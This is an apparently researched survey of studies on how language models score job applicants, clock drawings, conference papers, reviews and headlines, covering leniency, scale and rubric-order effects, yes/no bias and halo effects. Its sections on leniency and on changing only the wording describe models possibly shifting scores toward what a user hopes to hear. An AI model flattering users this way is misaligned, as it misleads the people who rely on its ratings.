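Grouping can also make an applicant's score depend on who else is in the request. Rilke and Sliwka formed their groups at random, so lucky and unlucky placements roughly canceled out in the averages, but that doesn't help a person who happens to appear beside four excellent candidates. Rating each application in several random groups and averaging the scores should reduce this problem, though it takes more requests.

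### Workers with a measured record

In an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka (2024), the online workers had each typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Each worker's true score was the percentage they got right across all ten pages. Human supervisors saw how many images a worker got right on one random page and rated the worker from 0 to 100, with instructions that the rating should reflect the true score. Supervisors also knew that the average worker got 42.5% right and how widely workers varied. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same rating task.

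Suppose a worker got 3 out of 10 on the page. The obvious rating is 30, but one page is weak evidence, since the worker may have been unlucky or drawn a page with a short time limit. A better estimate lies somewhere between 30 and the average of 42.5. Bayesian reasoning, the standard method for combining prior knowledge with new evidence, determines how far to go. Rilke and Sliwka estimated the ideal answer from the workers' true scores, and the model's ratings followed it closely. The line that fits them is:

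rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

For this worker it gives 36. In effect, the model started at the average and moved a little over halfway toward the page score.

People did this fairly well on average, but those who saw the same page score differed widely from one another. The model's ratings hardly varied, and its average error was about 9 points smaller than theirs after adjusting for how misleading each page was.

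Some supervisors also learned that their rating would set the worker's pay, at two cents a point. They rated workers 9.7 points higher for the same page score, which raised the worker's pay by about 19 cents. When the model received the same information, its ratings changed by less than a tenth of a point. Human leniency therefore comes partly from kindness or favoritism toward the person being rated, and the model showed no sign of either in this task.

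The researchers also had the model rate these workers on the two five-point scales. With verbal labels, the model put 56.5% of workers in the middle category. With the scale based on fifths, the leniency and crowding disappeared, even though the model rated each worker separately. The model had the same facts about the workers both times, but "among the best 20%", unlike "Exceeds Expectations", has a definite meaning when the distribution is known.

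Pulling ratings toward the average is thus sometimes correct. If the model knew little about most of the chief executives, it had good reason to avoid both the top and bottom categories, so the nearly empty bottom category is partly a sign of caution. But caution alone would have left the average at 3. The average was 0.57 points higher, which is better evidence of leniency than the 0.2% in the bottom category.

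A reference letter gives the model much less to base a rating on, because it contains no measured score and nobody can say how a typical letter for that job reads. The model's task with the workers was close to arithmetic, so its accuracy there is weak evidence of how well it would weigh a sentence such as "she was always on time."

### Clock drawings and the ends of the scale

Doctors sometimes screen patients for dementia by asking them to draw a clock showing 11:10. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* had four models score such drawings from 0 ("not recognizable as a clock") to 5 (an accurate clock). The 597 drawings in the test set already had reference scores, about 100 at each level, so a rater that matched them would use all six scores about equally often.

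When scoring clock drawings, the models avoided the ends of the scale. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have had a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that should have had a 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 5 to only three of those 100. An image-recognition system trained on thousands of scored clocks also made errors, but they did not lean toward the middle in this way. The percentage of scores within one point of the reference, a common summary statistic, does not show this difference, since it was 92% for GPT-5 and 91% for the trained system.

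As with the baseball estimates, some pull toward the middle is unavoidable at the ends of a scale. The researchers argue that GPT-5 was also reluctant to give extreme scores, and their argument is stronger for the bottom of the scale than for the top. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved one and to only two that deserved a 1. It could evidently distinguish the two groups, but it still gave most of the worst drawings a 1. For the top of the scale, the researchers point out that GPT-5 was able to give a 5, since it gave one to 26 drawings that deserved a 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that deserved one. That is about a quarter of each group, so GPT-5 probably couldn't tell the 4s from the 5s.

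Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised the share of true 5s that it scored correctly from 22% to 52%, but raised the share of true 0s scored correctly only from 35% to 41%. The researchers also tried removing the medical language from the request, in case it was making the model cautious, but this lowered the share of true 5s scored correctly to 5%.

Harm again depends on how people use the scores. The study counts a score of 3 or below as a sign of possible impairment, so neither of GPT-5's typical errors changes whether a patient is counted as possibly impaired. But the errors would make it harder for a doctor to follow a patient's decline from 1 to 0.

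These are drawings, and judging the shape of a clock may be harder for a model than reading a paragraph. On the employee profiles described earlier, by contrast, the models spread their ratings more widely than people did.

### Lenient and strict reviewers of scientific papers

Peer review offers the largest comparison between models' ratings and people's. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, publishes its reviews and scores, including those of rejected papers. Reviewers rate the writing as well as the research. For ratings of applicants or hotels, the results are evidence only about how generous models tend to be.

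*Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) found extreme leniency when it used a service running on GPT-4o models to review nearly every paper submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025. With a neutral request, only 35 of about 27,000 reviews gave a score just below the acceptance threshold, and none gave a lower one. The most common score was 8 out of 10, a clear acceptance. Adding the word "negative" to the request moved every score into the rejection range, mostly to 4, so the model could give low scores but did not by default.

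*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared three other models with human reviewers on 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 and Qwen3 both gave 7.9. The researchers had saved each paper as the reviewers first saw it. ICLR's website often holds only later versions that already address the reviewers' complaints, which may account for some of the generosity in Gen-Review.

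GPT-5's scores still correlated with people's at 0.62. On average, it scored accepted papers 0.87 points higher than rejected ones, while human reviewers scored them 1.53 points higher. Llama 4 gave almost every paper an 8, whether or not the conference had accepted it. Rescaling could therefore help with GPT-5's scores but not with Llama 4's.

Some models are strict. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), 12 models reviewed 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, another machine learning conference. Most gave higher scores than people did, by as much as 2.43 points for Llama-3.3-70B on the NeurIPS papers. But GPT-5.4 scored papers from ICLR 2023 and 2025 about half a point lower than people did. Models tend to overrate weak papers most, and Li and colleagues chose many accepted papers, while Fichtl and colleagues drew theirs at random and got mostly rejected ones. This could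 partly explain why GPT-5.4 was strict and GPT-5 was generous, but not why models that read the same papers differed.

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, made the cleanest comparison. Three models received identical instructions for 300 papers from ICLR 2026, 100 from each of three groups: rejected papers, those accepted for a poster session, and those accepted for a talk, which is the higher honor. The median scores were:

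| Conference's decision | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini was lenient toward rejected papers, posters and talks. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave rejected papers and posters scores close to human reviewers' scores, but scored talks lower. No model gave a 0 or a 10, though human reviewers used both, and no model reliably distinguished talks from posters.

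*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether 1,099 research proposals, taken from ICLR papers with the results removed, were sound. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals that reviewers had considered unsound. Llama-3.3-70B approved 98% of them, GPT-4o 94.5% and GPT-5.4 about 35%, so leniency can differ sharply between models from the same company. Unlike the models, the reviewers had seen the results. But when 12 researchers judged a subset of the proposals without results, the models still approved 65% of those the researchers rejected.

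Ho and colleagues then told the models to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong. The approval rate for unsound proposals fell to 20%, but the rate for sound ones also fell, from 92% to 36%. GPT-5.4, already the strictest model, rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6, which had been lenient, became much more accurate.

Leniency varies among language models. Some seem to have a lasting tendency. Llama-3.3-70B was among the most generous in two separate studies, and GPT-5.4 was never lenient on average in the studies described here. But the tendency also depends on the task. Gemini overrated papers, yet in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), a Gemini model predicted average ratings of 2.66 for videos that viewers had rated 3.51. A Qwen model in the same study clustered its predictions around the middle of the scale.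 In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), where models judged replies to people seeking support, the error ranged from 0.14 points too low to 0.82 too high on a five-point scale, depending on the model and the quality it was judging. GPT-4.1, as described earlier, estimated baseball fans' scores about a point too low. A company therefore has to test its own model on its own kind of description to know whether its ratings are inflated.

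### Where the leniency comes from

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models learn leniency from human writing. Performance reviews and articles about business leaders lean toward praise, so a model trained on them will tend to judge favorably. This explanation is plausible for ratings of chief executives and job applicants, but less plausible for peer review, where the human ratings are harsh and public. A model that copied ICLR reviewers would have averaged about 4 on Fichtl and colleagues' papers, but the three models averaged between 6.8 and 7.9. Skewed training text also doesn't easily explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which presumably learned from much of the same material, typically differed by two points on the same papers.

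Preference training might explain that difference, because companies do it differently and the people who compare answers may prefer generous ones. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* suggests a variant of this idea, that human raters pass on their own dislike of extreme scores, but does not test it. The most direct evidence counts against preference training as the explanation. Ho and colleagues compared a Qwen3.5 model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant, and the two versions approved proposals at similar rates. The comparison covers only one model family and one task, but it shows that a model can be lenient before it is trained as an assistant.

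Both of these explanations concern where a model's habits come from. Missing standards could explain when those habits affect the rating, and the study of online workers supports this explanation. GPT-5-mini overrated applicants but rated these workers without leniency when it had a measured result, the typical range and a scale tied to that range. The scale alone was not enough, because the model also had it when it overrated the applicants and when it put only one of the chief executives in the bottom fifth. The study can't show whether the measured result or the typical range mattered more, because the model had both for the workers and neither for the applicants.

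The clock drawings only partly fit this explanation, because the models avoided the ends of the scale even though every score had a written definition. But the definitions were loose (a 4 is "reasonably accurate" and a 5 is "accurate"), and adding scored examples made ratings at the top of the scale much more accurate. Models may need examples as well as definitions to apply a standard.

A model can also appear lenient because it fails to detect problems. When Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model rejected plans with obvious flaws, so it probably missed the flaws in at least some of the bad plans it approved. Similarly, a model that doesn't recognize a lukewarm reference as a warning will rate the applicant too highly, and telling it to be stricter won't help it detect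 the warning.

The most likely explanation combines these causes. Training gives each model a default level of generosity, which it applies when the request doesn't define a 2 or a 4 or when problems are hard to see in the text. If this is right, better standards should reduce both the average error and the differences between models, but nobody has yet tested this on descriptions of people or products. Another approach is retraining. In *GUIDE*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that off-the-shelf models gave research ideas mostly vague praise, and then trained a small model to match human reviewers' ratings.

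### Leniency toward a stranger

When GPT-5-mini gives a weak application a 2.3, the score is lenient, but there is little reason to call it flattery. The applicant is not in the conversation, and nothing in the request indicates what the user hopes to hear. An employer who asks for a rating presumably wants to know which applications are weak, and lenient scores make them harder to identify. Sycophancy would be a further shift, such as a rise from 2.3 to 3 when the user adds "this is my application."

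Leniency and sycophancy could still overlap. Many people who paste a job application into a chatbot wrote it themselves, and a model may have learned to respond as if the author were reading. In that case, some of the apparent leniency toward strangers would be sycophancy toward an author the model mistakes for the user. The bonus experiment doesn't rule this out, because the prompts identified who would benefit from a high rating, and that person was not the user. A better test would present the same applications and state that the user is the recruiter. If the ratings fell toward the assigned levels, part of the leniency would have depended on who the model took the user to be.

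## How the scale and the question change the score

Language models often rate the same thing differently when the rating scale changes, even after the ratings are converted to a common scale. A recruiter who rates an application from 1 to 5 one day and from −2 to 2 the next should give equivalent ratings if they have learned nothing new about the applicant.

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five current models score 5,000 film reviews for sentiment, 5,000 online comments for toxicity and 1,700 news sentences for political leaning. They used 16 scales, which differed in length (3, 5, 11 or 21 points), in whether they allowed decimals, and in whether they included negative numbers. They converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and compared scales that differed in only one of these ways. A single change moved scores by about 0.10 on average, or one point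 on a scale from 0 to 10, and moved about a fifth of the texts into a different third of the scale. Film reviews, which are the most similar of the three to descriptions of hotels or products, had the most stable scores, with 8% to 10% moving to a different third.

Some of this shift comes from rounding. A model that would give 0.7 if decimals were allowed must choose 0.5 or 1 on a three-point scale. If scores were evenly spread, rounding alone would move them by 0.125 on average. The measured shift on three-point scales was 0.146. The figures also include ordinary variation between runs, which Jo and colleagues did not subtract.

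Rounding can't explain the effect of negative numbers, because −5 to 5 has as many points as 0 to 10. Using negative numbers affected toxicity ratings the most. The models seem to have treated 0 as "not toxic" even when the instructions gave that meaning to the lowest number, so harmless comments scored in the middle of the scale. A user who asks how noisy a café is from −5 to 5 may have the same problem. Detailed scoring criteria barely affected any of these shifts.

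The range of the scale also affects how closely models' ratings match people's. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that, across six collections of texts, agreement was highest on a 0-to-5 scale and lowest on a 0-to-10 scale.

### Reordering and relabelling the rubric

A rubric defines each score, usually from lowest to highest. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models rate chatbot answers with the rubric in its usual order, reversed or shuffled. Other versions kept the usual order but replaced the numerals 1 to 5 with the letters E to A or with Roman numerals. The definitions stayed the same.

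On the largest of the four collections, which has 2,780 answers, reversing the list changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores. Those scores moved by about 1.2 points on average. Using letters changed 18.2% of GPT-4o's scores, and using Roman numerals changed 16.5%. Reversing the list changed 46.2% of the scores from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

The only control for ordinary variation was a temperature of 0, which makes the model choose its most likely token at each step, but scores can still vary at that setting. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it too and found that models reproduced between 64% and 98% of their own scores when the request was unchanged. GPT-4o's 23.6% could therefore be mostly an effect of order or mostly noise. The new scores were no worse on average, since their rank correlation with human scores went from 0.567 to 0.584.

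Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, used a better design. Six open models rated stories, summaries and chatbot answers, and they rated each text under ten orderings of a five-point rubric, with every score appearing twice in every position. A model that ignored position would choose each line of the rubric 20% of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last line 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B preferred the first line, choosing it 27.8% of the time, and the larger GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference.

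As a control, the models also rated each text ten times with the rubric in its normal order. When four texts competed, averaging over the ten orderings instead of the ten repeats changed the winner in 15% to 41% of cases. Some of these changes may only break ties, because ten repeats at temperature 0 give nearly the same whole number each time, while averaging over ten orderings produces fractions.

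When a single request asks for several scores, the order of the criteria also affects the scores. Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one quality of the summaries varied by up to 0.80 points out of 5 depending on where that quality appeared in the list. A café's score for cleanliness might depend on whether cleanliness comes before or after service, though Xu and colleagues tested only stories and summaries.

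Telling the models to ignore the order of the rubric had almost no effect. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced their bias toward certain positions by about a third. Averaging scores over random orderings also helped the models with a strong bias, and three orderings gave about two thirds of the improvement that ten did.

### Reversing the scale

Suppose a model gives a hotel description an 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is best. The user then asks again, with 1 as the best score and 10 as the worst. A consistent model should now answer 11 − 8 = 3. If it answers 5, that equals 11 − 5 = 6 on the original scale, two points below its first rating. On any scale, the converted score is the lowest score plus the highest score, minus the answer.

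Kim and colleagues ran this test on seven models and five collections of summaries and chatbot answers. Each model scored every text once on the normal scale, once on the reversed scale, and once more on the normal scale to measure ordinary variation. These are the results for four of the models on chatbot answers rated from 1 to 10:

| Model | Same score when repeated | Same score when reversed | Difference (points) |
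|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.6% | 62.3% | 33.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.2% | 50.0% | 27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 58.9% | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64.3% | 52.3% | 12.0 |

Gemma is the most sensitive of the four models to reversal, because it reproduces its scores almost perfectly when the scale stays the same. Without the repeated run, it would look like the steadiest. Reversal caused more disagreement than repetition in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and collection. The effect was often smaller on five-point scales, and was about 4 percentage points for GPT-5.4 on summaries. These percentages are based only on exact matches, so a one-point difference in score counts as much as a five-point one.

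Extra noise explains little of the gap, even if the reversed scale is harder to use. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on a subset of summaries and found that it reproduced 90.2% of its normal scores and 86.6% of its reversed ones, but only 65.0% matched across the two directions.

The researchers suggest averaging a normal score with a converted reversed one. This average was closer to human ratings than a single normal score in 13 of 14 comparisons, but averaging any two scores reduces noise. In 20 comparisons with same-direction pairs, the mixed pair never clearly beat both the normal pair and the reversed pair. Reversal is more useful for testing a model than for correcting its scores.

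Most models scored more consistently when judging whether a summary's claims matched the article than when judging its coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suspect that scores are less sensitive to the numbers on the scale when the model can check the criterion against a source. If so, a rating of how well a hotel meets a list of requirements should change less when the scale is reversed than a rating of its general appeal.

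### Asking for a yes or a no

A user can also ask for a verdict instead of a rating on a scale. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, 213 news headlines and asked them to answer as survey respondents with a given age, politics and background. The models rated each headline from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive) and, in separate requests, classified it as positive or negative.

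One version of the classification used the letters K and L instead of "yes" and "no". K meant positive in half the trials and negative in the other half, so a bias toward either letter would cancel out. Two other versions used ordinary yes-or-no questions.

| Request | Answer meaning "positive" | Share of positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rate from 1 to 6 | 4, 5 or 6 | 39.9% |
| Choose K or L | K or L, half the time each | 24.6% |
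| "Is this headline positive?" | Yes | 23.2% |
| "Is this headline negative?" | No | 59.3% |

The ratings from 1 to 6 showed no significant overall bias compared with human ratings. The K and L answers leaned negative, and the word "No" can't explain this because it was not an option. The last row shows a separate bias toward "No", as the share of positive answers more than doubled when "No" meant positive.

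The pull toward "negative" is the more convincing of the two. A plain factual headline may be neither positive nor negative, so "No" can be a sensible answer to both questions. On that reading, about 23% of the answers meant "positive", 41% meant "negative", and the rest meant neither. The instructions defined "No" as the opposite verdict, but a model could still have answered the question as people normally understand it.

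Lu and colleagues controlled for chance by setting the temperature to 0, using the same respondents in every condition and averaging over them. Their result for the six-point scale is still weak evidence that graded ratings are unbiased, because the five models differed and the margin of error was wide. The instruction to imitate a person may also have affected the answers.

Other studies differ on whether models lean toward "yes" or "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that replacing neutral A/B options with "yes" and "no" in English increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. But *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no".

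The order of the options also affects the answers. For *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) collected 1.35 million answers from ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas. The models said whether they approved of a course of action and, in separate requests, whether they opposed it. When "yes" was printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning was 91 percentage points less likely to favor an action when doing so meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". When "no" was printed first, the gap was 49 points. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, measures the model's bias toward the word "no". Half the difference between them, 21 points, measures its bias toward whichever option came last.

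GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias toward either word. But with neutral labels, it strongly tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether approval or opposition. If this tendency carries over to descriptions, the model could answer yes to both "Is this applicant suitable?" and "Is this applicant unsuitable?"

In Huang's study of moral dilemmas, graded ratings were more stable than yes-or-no answers. Their spread across equivalent wordings was between 0.10 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the bias in yes-or-no answers reached 0.91. Moral dilemmas differ greatly from hotel reviews, but Lu and colleagues' results on headlines also suggest that graded questions are more stable, so they are probably safer for descriptions too.

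### Favorite numbers

Models may also favor certain numbers whatever they are rating. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn propose a way to measure and correct this in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*. They ask the model for a random number within the range of the scale, using ten wordings of the request, and record the probability it gives each number. A model with no favorites would give every number the same probability. The correction for a score y is

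B(y) = log U(y) − log P(y)

where U(y) is the equal probability and P(y) is the one the model gave. When the model later rates a text, the method adds a multiple of B(y) to the model's raw value for each score before converting these values into probabilities. A small set of texts with human scores determines the multiple, which controls the strength of the correction.

For example, suppose that a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 gives 2 a probability of 0.1, 3 a probability of 0.2 and 4 a probability of 0.4. If all five numbers were equally likely, each would have a probability of 0.2. The model then rates a café on the same scale, giving probabilities of 0.1 for 2, 0.3 for 3 and 0.6 for 4, so the expected score is 3.5. With a multiple of 1, the correction doubles the café's probability for 2, leaves the one for 3 unchanged and halves the one for 4. Rescaled to add up to 1, the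 probabilities become 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, and the expected score falls to about 3.1.

The researchers tested five small open models on four tasks. Their better version puts the rating instructions before the request for a random number. With it, the average rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.34 to 0.38 for the coherence of summaries, and from 0.62 to 0.72 for the similarity of two sentences. Most of the gain in sentence similarity came from one Llama model, which went from 0.07 to 0.47. An older method, which uses the scores a model gives to an empty input such as "N/A", did better than this version on two of the four tasks.

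The correction hardly improved the models' ratings of how helpful chatbot answers were. Most of the models gave too many 3s on a scale from 0 to 4, but they didn't favor 3 when asked for a random number, so the correction made 3 even more likely. At least in that task, a general bias toward the number 3 doesn't explain the excess. Random choices may also be a poor guide to ratings, since a model may pick whatever number people tend to think of as random.

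Reversing the scale, so that 1 is best, tests more directly whether a model is lenient or favors a particular numeral. Suppose it gives most hotels an 8 out of 10. If it is lenient, it should give most of them a 3 on the reversed scale. If it favors the numeral 8, it will keep answering 8, which is now a poor score.

### Changing only the wording

Rewording the request can also change the score, even when the scale stays the same. Corbinuw, a machinist who posts on the forum LessWrong, became suspicious when Grok praised his reasoning after a long conversation, then called him ordinary when he asked again in different words. He gave Grok, ChatGPT and Claude transcripts of two conversations and asked each model to evaluate the person in ten differently worded requests, each in a new session. Grok gave one transcript 9.5 out of 10 when asked to grade it like a teacher, but 4 when asked to be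 as critical as possible. In the critical evaluation, it wrote that the person had no real interest in technical details, although the transcript included a technical exchange about cosmology.

Corbinuw calculated that the wording explained 71% to 95% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 33% and 56% for two people who took the same test. These percentages measure how consistently the scores follow the wording, not how far they move. For example, a model that always gave 7.2 to one kind of request and 7.0 to another would reach 100%.

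A pilot with two transcripts and two human raters can show that large swings happen, but not how common they are or whether models swing more than people. Each model answered each wording only once per transcript, so the effect of wording is hard to separate from chance. Random scores would produce an average figure of about 22% if the ten requests fell into three groups, and 44% if they fell into five. People can also remember their earlier answers, which would make them look steadier. Corbinuw acknowledges that Claude, one of the models tested, extracted some of the scores.

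Some of the wordings also asked for different things. A user who requests the harshest possible criticism should expect a lower score. One who requests a flattering evaluation has revealed what they hope to hear, so a higher score could be due to sycophancy. A larger test could use neutral paraphrases, such as "rate this person's reasoning" and "how good is this person's reasoning?", and repeat each one several times.

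## How models combine praise and criticism in one passage

Reviews often praise one thing and criticize another. A hotel guest might write:

> The hotel is on the old market square, two minutes from the station. Breakfast was good, with fresh bread and fruit. There was hair in the shower and a stain on the sheets.

Suppose a reader who saw each point alone would score the hotel's location 9 out of 10, its breakfast 7 and its cleanliness 2. The hotel's overall rating then depends on how the reader combines these scores.

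### Three ways to reach one rating

The simplest way is to average the three scores, which gives 6. A reader who cares most about cleanliness might instead give it 60% of the weight, with 25% for location and 15% for breakfast. The rating is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.25 × 9 + 0.15 × 7 = 4.5.

A third way is to form an overall impression that influences the score for every point. Suppose the stained sheets leave the reader with an impression of 2, and each score moves halfway toward it. If the market square sets the impression at 9 instead, the scores move halfway toward 9.

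| | Score on its own | Weight | Score after a bad impression | Score after a good impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 9 | 25% | 5.5 | 9 |
| Breakfast | 7 | 15% | 4.5 | 8 |
| Cleanliness | 2 | 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| Hotel's rating | 6 | 4.5 | 4 | 7.5 |

Reasonable travelers disagree about how much each fact about a hotel matters, so giving some facts more weight than others is not a bias. The halo effect is a bias, in which the overall impression changes the rating of an unrelated quality. For example, stained sheets might lower a hotel's rating for location, even though they don't affect its distance from the station.

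The hotel's rating doesn't show which of these happened, because a weighted average would also give the 4 in the table if cleanliness had two thirds of the weight and the other points had a sixth each. To find out, someone has to ask for a separate location score and see whether it is 9 or 5.5.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) summarizes research finding that weighted averages fit people's judgments well, and that even people with long experience of a task differ in the weights they use. Researchers can estimate such weights from many mixed reviews. *Beyond the Star Rating* (2026), for example, uses sentiment toward food, service and other aspects of a restaurant to explain its overall ratings.

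A user can also set the weights instead of leaving them to the model. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) does this for LLM judges by having a model pick the more important of two criteria at a time, then calculating weights from the results. The method is designed for judging chatbot answers, but a travel company could use it to decide how much cleanliness should count relative to location.

The baseball study roughly shows how a model weighs the parts of a mixed comment when it isn't told how to. Fans had also rated the staff, the food, the parking and other aspects of their visit. Hong and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with these ratings in much the same pattern as the fans' overall scores did. The staff rating had a correlation of 0.52 with the model's estimates and 0.57 with the fans' overall scores, and the parking rating had correlations of 0.36 and 0.39. The size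 of the model's error was almost unrelated to the rating of any one aspect, so giving too much weight to parking, for example, doesn't explain why its estimates were too low.

The model's estimates were less accurate for mixed comments, though. It rated its confidence in each estimate as high if the comment was clear and medium if it was mixed or said little. High-confidence estimates were too low by 0.55 points on average, and medium-confidence ones by 1.56. One fan who had given a 10 called the tailgating and the stadium awesome but said that the team and manager "SUCKS", and the model estimated 4. This pattern fits both explanations discussed earlier, that the model counts complaints too heavily and that fans leave out what they enjoyed.

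### Asch's experiment on the order of traits

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch gave two groups of people the same six words describing a person. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious", and the other heard the list in reverse. The first group tended to imagine an able person with some faults, while the second tended to imagine someone whose faults got in the way of their abilities. Psychologists call this greater influence of early information the primacy effect.

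Asch proposed that the first words create an impression that changes the meaning of the later ones. "Critical" can sound like a strength in someone intelligent and a vice in someone envious. On this view, the hotel could get a 7.5 or a 4 depending on whether the review opens with the square or the sheets. Another explanation is that people pay less attention to later words, so their judgment is a weighted average in which each word counts less than the one before.

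Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted the experiment for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 200 pairs, both job candidates were described with the same six adjectives, three favorable and three unfavorable, but one list began with the favorable words and the other with the unfavorable ones. In the first test, the model received both descriptions and chose one candidate to interview. In the second, it rated each candidate from 1 to 5 in a separate request, and Hämäläinen compared the two ratings.

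| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen together** | | | |
| Chose the candidate with praise first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Chose the candidate with criticism first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Made no choice | 3.5% | 5% | 100% |
| **Rated separately** | | | |
| Higher rating with praise first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Higher rating with criticism first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Same rating | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

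Claude refused to choose between the candidates in any pair, pointing out that both had the same characteristics in a different order. That was the best answer available, but Claude needed to see both lists to give it. When Claude rated the candidates separately, it gave them different scores in 22.5% of the pairs.

ChatGPT favored praise first when it saw the candidates together, but criticism first when it rated them separately. Gemini had no preference when it saw them together and a strong one when it rated them separately. A company therefore can't learn how order affects a model's ratings by having the model choose between two versions of a passage that differ only in order.

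Hämäläinen describes Asch's participants as seeing both candidates, but each heard only one order. The separate ratings are therefore closer to the original experiment and to how a recruiter would use a model. In all three models, these ratings show a recency effect, in which later information counts for more. Asch found the opposite.

Claude rated 45 pairs unequally and favored the candidate with criticism first in 35 of them, so the direction of the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Its size is less clear. On a five-point scale, a slight change in the model's probabilities can turn a 3 into a 4, so Gemini's 59% could come from many small shifts. Hämäläinen suggests that models give more weight to nearby words because they learn by predicting the next one, but this doesn't explain why ChatGPT favored the candidate with praise first when it was shown both.

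The lists are also very different from an ordinary reference. One list is "restrained - ungenerous - unreliable - humorous - strong - important". Both "restrained" and "shrewd" count as unfavorable in the experiment, which many employers would dispute. All three models are now old.

Newer results don't settle whether models give more weight to what they read first or last. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) gave Gemma 4, a recent open model from Google, two documents that contradicted each other on a fact. The model favored the earlier document in all ten conditions, but trivial wording changes, such as replacing "is" with "represents", made the strength of this preference vary about fivefold. Weighing good points against bad ones is a different task, because both can be true.

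Asch's study is also one of 12 classic experiments that *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reran with ten recent models in place of people. It scored each model on the estimated probability that the model's results and the human results support the same conclusion. The best combination of model and instructions scored 0.53 out of 1 across the 12 studies. Models tended either to reproduce a human effect closely or to miss it almost entirely, so a famous effect in people is weak evidence that a model will show it.

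The word "but" complicates tests of whether the order of praise and criticism in real prose affects a model's rating. "The sheets were stained, but the location is superb" sounds like a recommendation, while "The location is superb, but the sheets were stained" sounds like a warning. Both state the same facts, so a rating of the described quality should not change. An estimate of the guest's own score probably should, because people tend to put the deciding point after "but". A cleaner test would put the praise and criticism in separate sentences and vary their order.

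### Testing for a halo

The halo test in Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, covers things as well as people. A model reads a description of something a manager has to assess and rates one attribute on a seven-point scale. A second version adds praise or criticism of a different, supposedly unrelated attribute. A halo effect occurs if the rating moves in the direction of the added remark.

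The score for each test is the change in the rating divided by the larger of the two ratings. If praise for the unrelated attribute raises a rating from 4 to 6, the score is (6 − 4) / 6, or 0.33. The average over 20 models was 0.34, and every model had a positive average. The lowest was 0.14 for a very small Llama model that often failed to answer, and the highest was 0.53 for WizardLM-2 8x22B. GPT-4o scored 0.33. Choosing answers at random gave about zero.

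These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are out of date. The test design also has a weakness that would affect results for newer models. When a description says little about the attribute being rated, inferring it from another attribute can be sensible. A hotel with spotless rooms probably serves a better breakfast than a filthy one, because the same manager oversees the rooms and the breakfast. GPT-4o filled in the details of the test cases, including which attributes were unrelated, and the researchers checked only ten examples for each bias by hand.

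A more recent experiment found large effects in current models, although it measured prices. In *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to estimate the price of a necklace that had cost $2.43. The models read a description of someone wearing it, in one version with a tailored blazer against a wood-panelled wall and in another with casual clothes in a recycling yard. All six gave prices 2.2 to 3.9 times as high in the formal setting. Claude Fable 5 averaged $46 in the formal setting and $19 in the yard, and GPT-5.6 averaged $123 and $32.

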